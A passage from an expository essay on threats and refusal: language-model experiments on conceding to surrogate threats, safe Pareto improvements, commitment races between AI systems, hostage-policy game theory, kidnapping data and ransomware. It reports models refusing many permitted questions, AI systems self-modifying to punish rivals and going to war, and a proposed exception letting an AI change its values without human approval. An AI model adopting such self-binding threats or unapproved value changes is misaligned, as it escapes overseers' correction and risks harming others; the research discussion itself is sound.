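| Single prompt, answering without reasoning first | much worse than the other methods | over 10% |
| Single prompt, reasoning first | much worse than the other methods | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9% |
| Three prompts | close second | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |

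Three separate prompts worked best overall because the prompt for deciding whether to concede left out the surrogate goal and described only an ordinary threat. With a single prompt, the model could infer that carrying out the threat would do the user no real harm, which might make it less likely to concede. Separate prompts also limit side effects, because the model receives the original text unchanged if it detects no surrogate threat.

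Fine-tuning and the three prompts had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with the single prompt, mostly because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before with that prompt, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

The comparison between fine-tuning and the three prompts isn't quite even. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and they tested it on 32 scenarios left out of its training. GPT-3.5 also refused so many of the rewriting requests that the three-prompt method produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

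The experiment also had no real threatener. It showed that a model can respond in much the same way to both kinds of threat, but it didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless kind. In practice, Alice would also need to trust that Bob was running the three prompts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

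The scenarios allowed only two responses, conceding or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Higher demands

Making conflict less harmful can encourage people to risk it more often, much as insurance can make drivers less careful. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects that agents may demand more if they know a safe Pareto improvement will reduce the harm from conflict. Others would then have reason not to take part.

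The Center's proposed answer is participation independence. An agent has this property if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. In one example, two AI systems are negotiating over a successor. One demands 50% of the influence over the successor's values, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if their demands clash, each will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Participation independence requires them to keep demanding 50% and 80%, as they would have without the agreement, so that neither loses bargaining power by taking part.

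Some researchers want a stricter condition, which the Center calls foreknowledge independence. An agent might expect the other side to take part and therefore demand 60%, whether or not the other side actually does. If the agent would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that the other side would refuse, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If the other side does refuse, the inflated demand could cause a real conflict. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

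An agent can also invite exploitation by offering a fallback unconditionally. The Center identifies this flaw in the program DiGiovanni and colleagues used for their main theorem. The program offers its fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively they bargain, so they have little to lose by demanding more. One fix is to offer the fallback only to those who don't bargain harder because of it. The Center thinks this is straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

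Participation independence is also hard to verify, because it concerns what an agent would have demanded in a situation that never happened. Programs that can read each other's code could check this, but most negotiators can't. A surrogate goal might make verification easier, since Alice may only need to confirm that Bob's agent has the goal and that Bob has left the decision to the agent. The Center lists this as an open question.

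Those who refuse to take part might also bargain harder against everyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details of each person's policy. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but it still needs to check this.

Even if all these results hold, they may not show that Bob should adopt a surrogate goal. Oesterheld points out that a policy can be better than the default without being better than every alternative. A surrogate goal could make Bob's existing policy less dangerous but still save him less than a firm commitment to refuse. Bob can combine the two, but the order matters. If he adopts the surrogate goal first, his agent decides how to respond to threats while it still cares about them. If he decides afterwards, when the threats are harmless to him, he will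 be tempted to have the agent refuse them all, and the redirection fails.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. They might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, but then the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left nobody to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human. It expects this to add very little risk, although developers would have to trust the system to judge when the exception applies.

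## Whether a refusal can be believed and who commits first

A policy of refusing protects Bob only against threateners who believe he will stick to it. They have reason to doubt him, because once Alice has committed to pressing the button, he saves $9,000 by breaking his word. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

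### A pledge that becomes too expensive to keep

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in advance not to negotiate with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the stages of their game:

1. The government decides how much to spend on security. The more it spends, the likelier an attempt to seize hostages is to fail.
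2. The terrorists estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of then winning concessions. They attack if they expect to gain.
3. If they seize hostages, the government concedes or refuses.

The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a hostage-taking that wins concessions, or a hostage-taking that wins none. A government that pledges never to concede hopes for no attack.

Suppose the terrorists value a concession at 100, lose 50 if the attempt fails and lose 10 if the government refuses. If half of all attempts fail and the government concedes with probability *q*, their expected gain is

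½(−50) + ½[100*q* − 10(1 − *q*)] = 55*q* − 30.

They attack only if *q* is above 6/11, or about 55%. With weaker security, so that only one attempt in five fails, they attack if *q* is above about 20%.

Lapan and Sandler found that the success of a no-negotiation pledge depends on four conditions:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
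- The government spends enough on security to stop terrorists from seizing hostages at all.

Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. The last is stricter than the example needs, since terrorists who lose 10 from every refusal would not attack if they believed the pledge, even with modest security. But some groups want publicity or martyrdom. If a refused hostage-taking is worth 60 to them instead of −10, their expected gain is 5 + 20*q*, so they attack even if the government never concedes.

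The second condition fails because the government doesn't know who the hostages will be. Suppose conceding harms the government by 10 units and refusing usually harms it by 4, but one hostage-taking in ten involves people whose deaths would harm it by 25. The government will break its pledge in that case. A concession rate of 10% is too low to attract terrorists who seize people at random, but those who can choose their hostages will target the people for whom the government would concede.

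Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but it was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom militants seized at Maalot in May 1974. The Reagan administration had the same policy, but it traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in the Irangate scandal of 1985–86. Weir and Jenco were clergymen and Jacobsen ran a hospital, so a government may break its word even for hostages who don't hold high office.

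To discourage concessions, Sandler and Arce suggest a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for officials who give in. In the example, any penalty above 15 would make the government refuse even in the worst case. The government would then lose the full 25 whenever terrorists ignored the pledge and seized such hostages anyway.

### How a small doubt can sustain a reputation

A target who expects many threats also has a reputation to protect, since refusing early threats may deter later ones. Selten's chain-store paradox challenges this argument. Suppose Bob will face exactly 20 threateners, one after another, and everyone knows his payoffs. Once the twentieth has committed to her threat, he has no later threats to deter, so he pays. The nineteenth can foresee this. Refusing her would not deter the twentieth, so Bob pays her too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to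 the first. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that in the chain store's place he would still fight the early competitors.

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, dropped the assumption that everyone is certain what the target is like. Suppose threateners think Bob might be stubborn and never pay. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Alice's button destroy only $1,500 of his money, so that refusing costs an ordinary Bob $500 more than paying. Alice still demands $1,000, and pressing the button still costs her $500. She therefore stays away if she thinks the chance that he will refuse is more than two thirds.

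An ordinary Bob will pay the last threatener, so she stays away only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to be stubborn.

If two threateners are left, an ordinary Bob may refuse the first to make the second think he is stubborn. He can't always do this, because a refusal would then reveal nothing about him. In equilibrium, he refuses just often enough that anyone who sees a refusal thinks there is a two-thirds chance he is stubborn. The total chance of a refusal is then one and a half times the original chance that he is stubborn, which is enough to deter the first threatener if the original chance was above 4/9.

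Each additional threatener multiplies the required chance by two thirds, so with *n* threateners to come, the required chance is (2/3)^*n*. With ten to come, a 1.7% chance that Bob is stubborn is enough. If there are 100 threateners and the chance is 2%, the first 91 leave him alone, and threats begin only when nine are left.

Reputation is harder to build when the harm is large. With the original button, refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, so an ordinary Bob will refuse to build a reputation only if doing so prevents more than nine later threats. Later threateners also have to learn that he refused, or his refusal won't deter them.

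Alice can build a reputation too, and more cheaply. Pressing the button costs her $500, so she gains if this persuades even one later victim to pay $1,000 instead of refusing. Sandler and Arce describe a 1993 model by Lapan and Sandler in which a government judges a terrorist group's strength from its first attacks. In one equilibrium, the government surrenders to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level. It prefers this to never surrendering, although it will sometimes misjudge a group's strength and regret it.

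### Critical risk and commitment devices

Bob may doubt Alice's threat just as she doubts his refusal. In a March 1959 lecture, which RAND published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg analysed how believable a threat has to be. In his analysis, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish it. Since punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, the threatener has to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply.

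Ellsberg's answer uses the victim's critical risk, the highest probability of punishment at which the victim would still resist. It equals

(payoff from resisting unpunished − payoff from complying) / (payoff from resisting unpunished − payoff from resisting and suffering punishment).

Bob's critical risk is ($10,000 − $9,000)/($10,000 − $0), or 10%. Alice can succeed by convincing him that the chance she will press the button is above 10%, or by lowering his critical risk, which falls to 5% if she demands only $500. Bob can raise his critical risk by making payment more expensive for himself. If he has signed a contract to give $2,000 to charity whenever he pays a threatener, conceding costs him $3,000 and his critical risk is 30%.

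Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible, and a target can use versions of all of them to make a refusal plausible.

| Technique | How Alice could use it | How Bob could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bind oneself irrevocably | Build a machine that presses the button if Bob refuses | Put his money in a trust that cannot pay threateners |
| Put up a forfeit | Deposit money that she loses if she backs down | Deposit money that he loses if he pays |
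| Make the other side unsure what would be rational | Hint that she might profit from pressing the button | Hint that he has insurance |
| Appear irrational, or be irrational | Become known for her rages | Become known for preferring ruin to surrender |

Alice needs a much smaller forfeit than Bob to commit herself. She will press the button after a refusal if backing down would cost her more than $500. But if Bob is certain that she will press it, he needs a forfeit of more than $9,000 to make refusing worthwhile. Neither loses the deposit if the other side gives way. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a threat hurts the person who made it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds, so strong threats are tempting to anyone confident of success.

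The main ways to commit to refusing a threat are laws, delegation and public vows. A law can punish payment or freeze the money. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions cannot change, because the other side then has no reason to press for more. A public vow puts the speaker's reputation at risk, but several G8 governments still broke their pledge not to pay ransoms.

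A vow may also change how the person who makes it will feel. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) studied games like this one. The first player can share $20, keeping $7 and giving the second player $13, or try to grab $17. If the first player tries to grab the $17, the second either accepts the remaining $3 or punishes the grab, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money will accept the $3, so warning the first player beforehand should make no difference.

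In their theory, people who do worse than they expected become frustrated and want to hurt whoever is responsible. A second player who gives a warning and believes it will work expects to get $13. If the first player grabs anyway, the second player can get at most $3, which is $10 less than expected. The theory multiplies this $10 disappointment by the first player's payoff of $17 and by *θ*, a number that measures how prone the second player is to anger. Accepting is then worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17, and punishing is worth zero, so the second player punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018.

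In the experiment, some of the second players could send a message first. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that threats changed what people expected, made costly punishment more common and deterred the other player from grabbing. This is good evidence that a message alone can partly commit people to what they say. But the second player gives up only $3 to punish, while Bob would have to give up $9,000 to keep his word.

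### The symmetry objection

The argument that Bob should commit to refusing assumes that Alice will look at his policy and then do whatever is best for her. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni asks why Bob should be confident of this. Bob does not adapt his policy to hers, because that would let her exploit him. Alice may reason the same way and commit to threatening him whatever his policy is, hoping he will adapt to her.

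Suppose each must decide whether to commit without knowing whether the other already has. If either waits, the other will commit first.

- If Alice waits, she gets nothing. If she commits, she gains $1,000, unless Bob has already committed to refusing, in which case she loses $500. Committing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he has already done so is below two thirds.
- If Bob waits, he pays $1,000. If he commits, he loses nothing, unless Alice has already committed, in which case he loses $10,000. Committing is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that she has already done so is below one in ten.

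If Alice puts the chance that Bob has committed at 50%, and Bob puts the chance that Alice has at 5%, both will commit and she will press the button. Each decision is reasonable given what that person believed. DiGiovanni makes the same point about AI systems. A conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but the risk may still have been worth taking given what was known beforehand.

Calibrated refusal has the same problem, because it deters only threateners who take the target's policy into account. DiGiovanni argues that it would prevent conflict in general only if nearly all powerful agents adopted it, or if the others reliably adapted to those who did.

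Bob is more cautious than Alice because he has far more to lose, so their positions are not exactly symmetric. A counterthreat from Bob would make Alice more cautious too. The objection shows that refusal isn't guaranteed to prevent threats, but not that threats will be common.

### Commitment races

If the side that commits first does better, both sides have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions, not about how they came to face their current options. He calls them "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the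 other.

An agent can commit first without acting earlier in time, because the order depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides. An agent that works out in advance that its rival will never back down faces the same pressure to yield as one that has watched the rival commit. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought very much.

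This can lead to disaster even if both agents only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, find that each counts the other's demand as bullying, and go to war.

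Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems would be tempted to commit before they were wise enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. They would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each could gain by committing before the others.

Another objection is that people seldom make serious threats or fight damaging battles, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems could be different because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, and others might find these commitments easier to believe. Some would also be hard to retaliate against. AI systems might care less about reputation if they did not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority to stop them.

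Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, though he later called the problem one of the most important things to think about. One of his examples of human commitments is a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She would have been in danger if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

### Threateners who behave like falling stones

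Alice can make her threat harder to resist by giving up control of it. Suppose she builds a machine that demands $1,000 from Bob and presses the button if he refuses, and then she walks away. Bob can't change how the machine will respond to a refusal. Yudkowsky argued that a target should be as unresponsive to threats as a rock, but a threatener can also make herself unresponsive to refusals.

Companies do something milder when they make customers deal with staff who have no authority to offer refunds. Arguing with the staff is useless, but the company could still change its policy if enough customers refused to accept it.

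Defenders of refusal reply that Bob should ask why the stone is falling. If it came loose by itself, he should swerve, since swerving won't make other stones fall. If somebody pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, he should treat it as a threat from that person. Alice built her machine only because she expected Bob to pay, so on this view he should refuse.

This reply works if Bob can find out where the machine came from, but Alice has good reason to hide it. She might even change her own preferences so that she enjoyed pressing the button. Her current motives would look the same as those of someone who had never cared how Bob would respond. If he can't tell the difference, he has to fall back on the break-even share of undeterred threateners.

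Becoming a stone also has a disadvantage for Alice, because she can no longer bluff. Normally she can back down after a refusal and lose nothing, but with the machine each refusal costs her $500.

### Whether transparency helps the target

AI agents that could inspect one another's code would find it harder to bluff. DiGiovanni separates two causes of conflict, and transparency helps mainly with the first, which is that each side may suspect the other of exaggerating its strength. If both sides could verify their chances of winning, they could more easily agree to divide the prize according to those chances instead of fighting. The second cause is that both sides have already committed to incompatible demands, and inspecting the code at that point would only confirm that they are going to fight.

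Transparency tends to help whoever has already committed. If Alice inspects Bob's agent and finds that it never pays, she has no reason to threaten it. But if Bob's agent hasn't committed and finds that a machine will certainly press the button unless it is paid, the agent has a reason to pay. An agent that adapts to what it learns may therefore be worse off if it can inspect the machine.

Agents that can read one another's code can also make their commitments conditional. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players use this program, neither can gain by switching to one that defects. DiGiovanni points out that this works because both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. But Alice wants Bob to pay and Bob wants her to leave him alone, so reading each other's code doesn't settle who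 should give way.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that AI systems might bind their subagents to instructions that others can audit, which would make conditional cooperation possible. It also says that the same ability could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

Each side also needs to know that the code it inspects is the code that will run. Alice could show Bob a machine that seems unstoppable but has a hidden off switch, and Bob could show her an agent that never pays while keeping a separate bank account for emergencies.

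### Will advanced agents threaten one another?

Some arguments that advanced agents will avoid threats rely on updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. If refusing threats looked best beforehand, the agent still refuses after Alice has committed, so she gains nothing by committing first.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) disputes that this is enough. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected to its picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. He argued that such an agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. In his view, knowledge would be harmful only if another agent were willing to lose something to punish others for learning.

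Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but thought it was difficult to decide beforehand which facts should affect what they do. Bob's agent avoids ruin if it pays whenever Alice is truly committed, but this gives her a reason to commit. She can't exploit it in this way if it ignores her commitment, though it may then lose everything. The better policy depends on what the agent expected others to do, and agents with different expectations may choose policies that clash. DiGiovanni also concludes that two updateless agents again face a game of Chicken in which neither responds to the other's choice.

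The two sides also disagree about how much intelligence will help. One side thinks a much more capable system might solve coordination problems that people can't. Soto replies that some tasks get harder as the players improve. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may get better at cooperating, but they may also get better at securing a larger share. Soto's argument gives reason to doubt that intelligence will solve the problem, although it doesn't rule out that cooperation will improve faster than exploitation.

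DiGiovanni doubts that advanced agents will all come to bargain the same way. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model a dispute differently or have learned from different opponents. They may also gain enough power to enter dangerous disputes before they become good at bargaining. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he disagrees with people who think the theory makes this nearly certain.

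Several considerations make peace more likely. DiGiovanni thinks fair demands are generally safer than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. Targets can also cooperate to refuse threats, since each benefits when others refuse. Threateners have less reason to cooperate when they compete for the same money, although each benefits if another punishes a target for refusing. But an agent that thinks its opponent will back down may still risk conflict.

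A reader of Soto's post suggested that agents should respond to anything they work out by reasoning but stay updateless about what they observe. This would remove the incentive to stop thinking early. Soto answered that agents would gain from this rule only if others followed it too, and that some might make commitments before they had converged on it. He still thought that almost all deliberation would probably be safe in practice.

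*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that agents avoid simulating one another until they have committed, so that neither can influence the other's choice. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims instead that the proposal might stop a small clash between demands from escalating into disaster, assuming both sides have already raced to commit.

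Some readers of DiGiovanni's post thought people could leave these problems to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. He replied that the first powerful systems might face commitment races before understanding them, and that their developers might already have locked in bad bargaining policies. He thought one such mistake would be to train a system to make fair demands and reject unfair ones without preparing it for opponents who won't adapt.

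## Whether concessions brought more threats in kidnapping, ransomware and diplomacy

The case against giving in depends on threateners noticing who gives in and threatening those people more. The long record of kidnappings can be used to check this, because governments have had different ransom policies for decades. In a 2012 speech, David Cohen, the US under-secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said that hostage-takers preferred not to seize Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they understood they would receive no ransom.

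### Who gets kidnapped

The number of hostages from each country gives Cohen's view little support. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) compared nationalities using a University of Maryland database of terrorist incidents. Jenkins began studying hostage-taking for the think tank RAND in the early 1970s and later worked on cases that ended in ransoms. New America's separate count also includes hostages taken by pirates.

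| Nationality | Government's reputation | Kidnappings, 1970–2016 (Jenkins) | Hostages, 2001–2016 (New America) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | refuses | 356 | 225 |
| British | refuses | 149 | 137 |
| French | pays | 143 | 143 |
| German | pays | 108 | not given |
| Italian | pays | not given | 148 |

Americans top both lists, but that may be because more of them are within reach of kidnappers. If at least two and a half times as many Americans as French people live and work in dangerous places, the average American there is no more likely to be kidnapped than the average French person. Britain and France make a better comparison because their populations are similar in size, and their hostage totals are almost the same. But their exposure differs, since more French than British citizens live in North Africa, where al-Qaeda's affiliates have taken many hostages. Single incidents can also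 distort the totals, as when one group in Niger seized 22 Italians.

A policy can protect a particular nationality only if kidnappers know whom they are seizing. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found that jihadist groups mostly took whoever they came across. Nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages afterwards, but not who was taken. In some countries, criminal gangs kidnap anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists.

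This makes the similar totals less informative than they look. If kidnappers can't choose victims by nationality, a French ransom encourages them to seize more foreigners in general, including Britons. The totals would then show no difference between the two countries even if ransoms caused many kidnappings. Loertscher and Milton found little sign that groups targeted particular nations, but thought ransoms might still encourage groups to expand their operations generally.

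The number of Americans kidnapped doesn't show whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers either. The United States adopted its no-concessions policy in 1973, after President Nixon publicly refused to give in to kidnappers in Khartoum, who then killed two American diplomats and a Belgian. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. These numbers mostly track where armed groups were active, such as Lebanon in the 1980s and Colombia in the 1990s. With an average of about eight cases a year, any effect of the policy would be hard to detect.

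It is also unclear how far kidnappers saw American policy as a refusal. The policy binds only the American government. Families and employers have often paid, and other governments have released prisoners to free American hostages. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 cases, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from a government or a company. Some deals may be secret. When al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released the journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after talks with Qatar, everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but many people suspected that the captors had received something.

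Other kidnappers would gain from a refusal. They may want publicity, a human shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government's obstinacy. Refusing concessions does not deter these kidnappers, so counting them with those who want money makes any deterrent effect look smaller.

### Whether one success leads to more kidnappings

Brandt and colleagues examined whether kidnappings of citizens from a group of countries became more frequent after kidnappers had won concessions. They compared the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for conceding: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers of each group's citizens won concessions.

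| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The method, a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, treats the number of kidnappings in a month as random around an average rate. If the average is two a month, chance alone will produce no kidnappings in about 14% of months and five or more in about 5%, so a busy month doesn't prove that anything has changed. A changepoint is a date when the underlying rate, or its relationship with other factors, shifts. Researchers use the data to estimate how probable each possible date is, rather than choosing the dates themselves. Brandt and Sandler applied such a model to earlier hostage-takings and found ten changepoints for kidnapping between 1968 and 2005, including one in November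 2004, when kidnappings in Iraq declined.

Between changepoints, the expected number of kidnappings depends on other factors, such as how often kidnappers have recently won concessions. Models of this kind usually take the form

λ = exp(*a* + *bx*),

where λ is the expected number of kidnappings, *x* measures recent successes, and the data determine *a* and *b*. Each extra unit of *x* multiplies the expected number by exp(*b*). If *b* were 0.5, for example, one more unit of success would mean about 65% more kidnappings.

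Brandt and colleagues estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%. The 87% estimate is for the United States and Britain, which avoided that increase by mostly refusing to concede. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler summarizes the result as, "You're essentially trading one for one." If this were exactly right, every hostage freed by a ransom would be replaced by another, and a government that always paid would have to keep paying.

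The researchers don't claim that refusing keeps a country's citizens safe. Sandler said Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, but that kidnappers would take even more of them if it paid. The totals in the previous table are consistent with this, since a country can have the most hostages and still have fewer than it would if it paid.

The result is the best statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping, but the way the countries are grouped makes it hard to interpret. Eight of the ten conceding countries also belong to the European Union, so two of the three groups overlap too much to confirm each other independently. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten countries known for conceding. Other governments made some of those concessions, and the Reagan administration secretly made others. The later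 period is a fairer comparison, but even then kidnappers won concessions in about one case in ten for Americans and only about one in four for citizens of the ten countries.

Concessions and kidnappings could also rise together without the concessions causing the kidnappings. A kidnapping group that grows stronger, or moves into an area with many poorly protected Europeans, may win more concessions and carry out more kidnappings. Jenkins raises this problem for al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. He calls the findings robust, but wants a closer look at such circumstances before accepting that refusal deters kidnappers.

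### What happens to the kidnappers

Jenkins gives more weight to whether the authorities catch kidnappers and destroy their groups. His evidence comes largely from case studies that RAND began in the 1970s.

Brazil's government repeatedly gave in to urban guerrillas who kidnapped diplomats. It freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, seized in September 1969. It also met the demands of those who seized the Japanese consul general in February 1970, and freed 40 prisoners for the German ambassador that June. When guerrillas took the Swiss ambassador in December, it freed 70. The number of prisoners demanded had more than quadrupled in little over a year. But after each release the government cracked down on the groups responsible. It reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, and its interrogators commonly used torture. Jenkins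 writes that the guerrillas lost the war despite winning every negotiation.

Uruguay refused to make concessions, and kidnappings continued there too. The Tupamaros, its main guerrilla group, killed an American adviser after the government rejected their demand to release 150 prisoners, and later seized the British ambassador. They often used kidnappings for publicity, which they could get even when the government refused their demands.

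Argentina's government also refused, but companies paid. The guerrillas began kidnapping executives instead of officials, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, kidnappers seized local employees. One kidnapping in Argentina could raise more than a million dollars, while the Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

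By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, despite their different policies, as the authorities suppressed the groups responsible. Jenkins adds that families in the United States routinely paid criminal kidnappers, yet such kidnappings remained uncommon because the police were likely to catch them. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect. A likely prison sentence, like a fine for making threats, can deter kidnappers even when every family pays.

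We can't tell how much each measure contributed from three countries under repressive or increasingly repressive governments. In Brazil, for instance, the economy was also improving, and the popular uprising that the guerrillas wanted never came. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce later kidnappings, and attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This seems to conflict with Jenkins's view, although killing some kidnappers is different from arresting most of them or destroying their organisation.

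The same problem affects the decline in embassy takeovers, which people often cite in favour of refusal. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* describes how terrorists took over fewer embassies as governments became more resistant to their demands. Governments were also fortifying their embassies, so either change could have caused the decline.

Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground". Cases from Brazil, Argentina and 1980s Lebanon support his view. During the Irangate arms deals, captors in Lebanon released some hostages and seized others, so they still had hostages to trade.

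### Concessions that leave extremists in charge

Violence can increase after a concession even if the concession didn't make the government look weak. In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita proposes that moderates accept the offer and stop fighting, which leaves extremists in control of the movement.

One of his examples is ETA, the Basque separatist group, which killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain gave the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people in 1978–1980. Palestinian attacks killed more people in the four years after the 1993 Oslo agreement than in the 15 years before it. The Omagh bombing, the deadliest attack in thirty years of conflict in Northern Ireland, came a few months after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998.

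In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a movement contains two factions that disagree about how much of its resources to spend on violence. While both are active, the movement's level of violence is

*T* = λ*t*ₑ + (1 − λ)*t*ₘ,

where *t*ₑ is the level the extremists prefer, *t*ₘ is the level the moderates prefer and λ now stands for the extremists' influence. Suppose the movement has 100 units of resources, extremists would spend 80 on violence, moderates would spend 20, and they have equal influence. The movement then spends 50. If the moderates accept a deal and a tenth of the resources disappear with them, extremists who still spend 80% will devote 72 units to violence. Violence rises by 44% even if nobody has changed their opinion of the government. It falls only if the split costs the movement more than three eighths of its resources.

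The government may still gain from the deal, because former members know how the organisation works and can help to defeat those who remain. Bueno de Mesquita cites the Italian police, who used former terrorists to infiltrate left-wing groups, and the Provisional IRA's part in the crackdown on the Real IRA after Omagh. This help also makes the government's promise believable, because the moderates can stop helping if the government breaks it. But if every faction laid down its weapons at once, the government would no longer need their help and would have less reason to keep its word, so in the model a deal cannot bring peace with everyone.

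Other explanations fit the same cases. Extremists may attack during negotiations to wreck them, security forces may relax too early, or, as Lapan and Sandler's work suggests, a concession may make the government look weak. These explanations make different predictions. If extremists only want to wreck the talks, violence should fall once the talks end. If the government looks weak, unrelated groups should also start making threats. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation predicts lasting violence from the members who rejected the deal, but makes no prediction about unrelated groups.

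The idea that concessions can cost a group its moderates applies much better to political settlements than to ransoms, since a kidnapping gang doesn't usually lose its moderates when somebody pays it. Groups may also respond differently to the same concession. START's *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), a literature review on violent extremist organisations (VEOs), calls the research on concessions and later attacks inconclusive. It cites a model by Sandler in which concessions are effective against groups that dislike risk but not against groups that accept it.

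### Ransomware and bans on paying

Criminals who use ransomware encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Most want only money, which removes one of the main complications in the kidnapping evidence. Payments and attacks both rose quickly for several years. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) puts worldwide payments at $220 million in 2019 and more than $1 billion in 2023, and warns that victims probably under-report them. In Britain, organisations reported 158 incidents to the data protection regulator in 2019 and 1,253 in 2023, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025). They reported 600 in the first nine months of 2024, down from 895 in the same months of 2023.

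Attacks and payments may have risen together because payments attract attackers, but more attacks also produce more payments. Attacking became easier over the same period because criminal groups began renting their software to people without technical skills for a share of the ransom.

*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which about 56% of organisations with encrypted data got it back by paying in 2024. The median payment that year was $2 million, up from $400,000 in 2023. Leaving files encrypted costs the attacker almost nothing, so the deterrence threshold, the share of victims who must pay for attackers to break even, is roughly the cost of an attack divided by the ransom. If an attack costs $20,000 and the ransom is $2 million, that share is 1%. If half of those who now pay refused, criminals would earn much less, but attacks would still be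 highly profitable.

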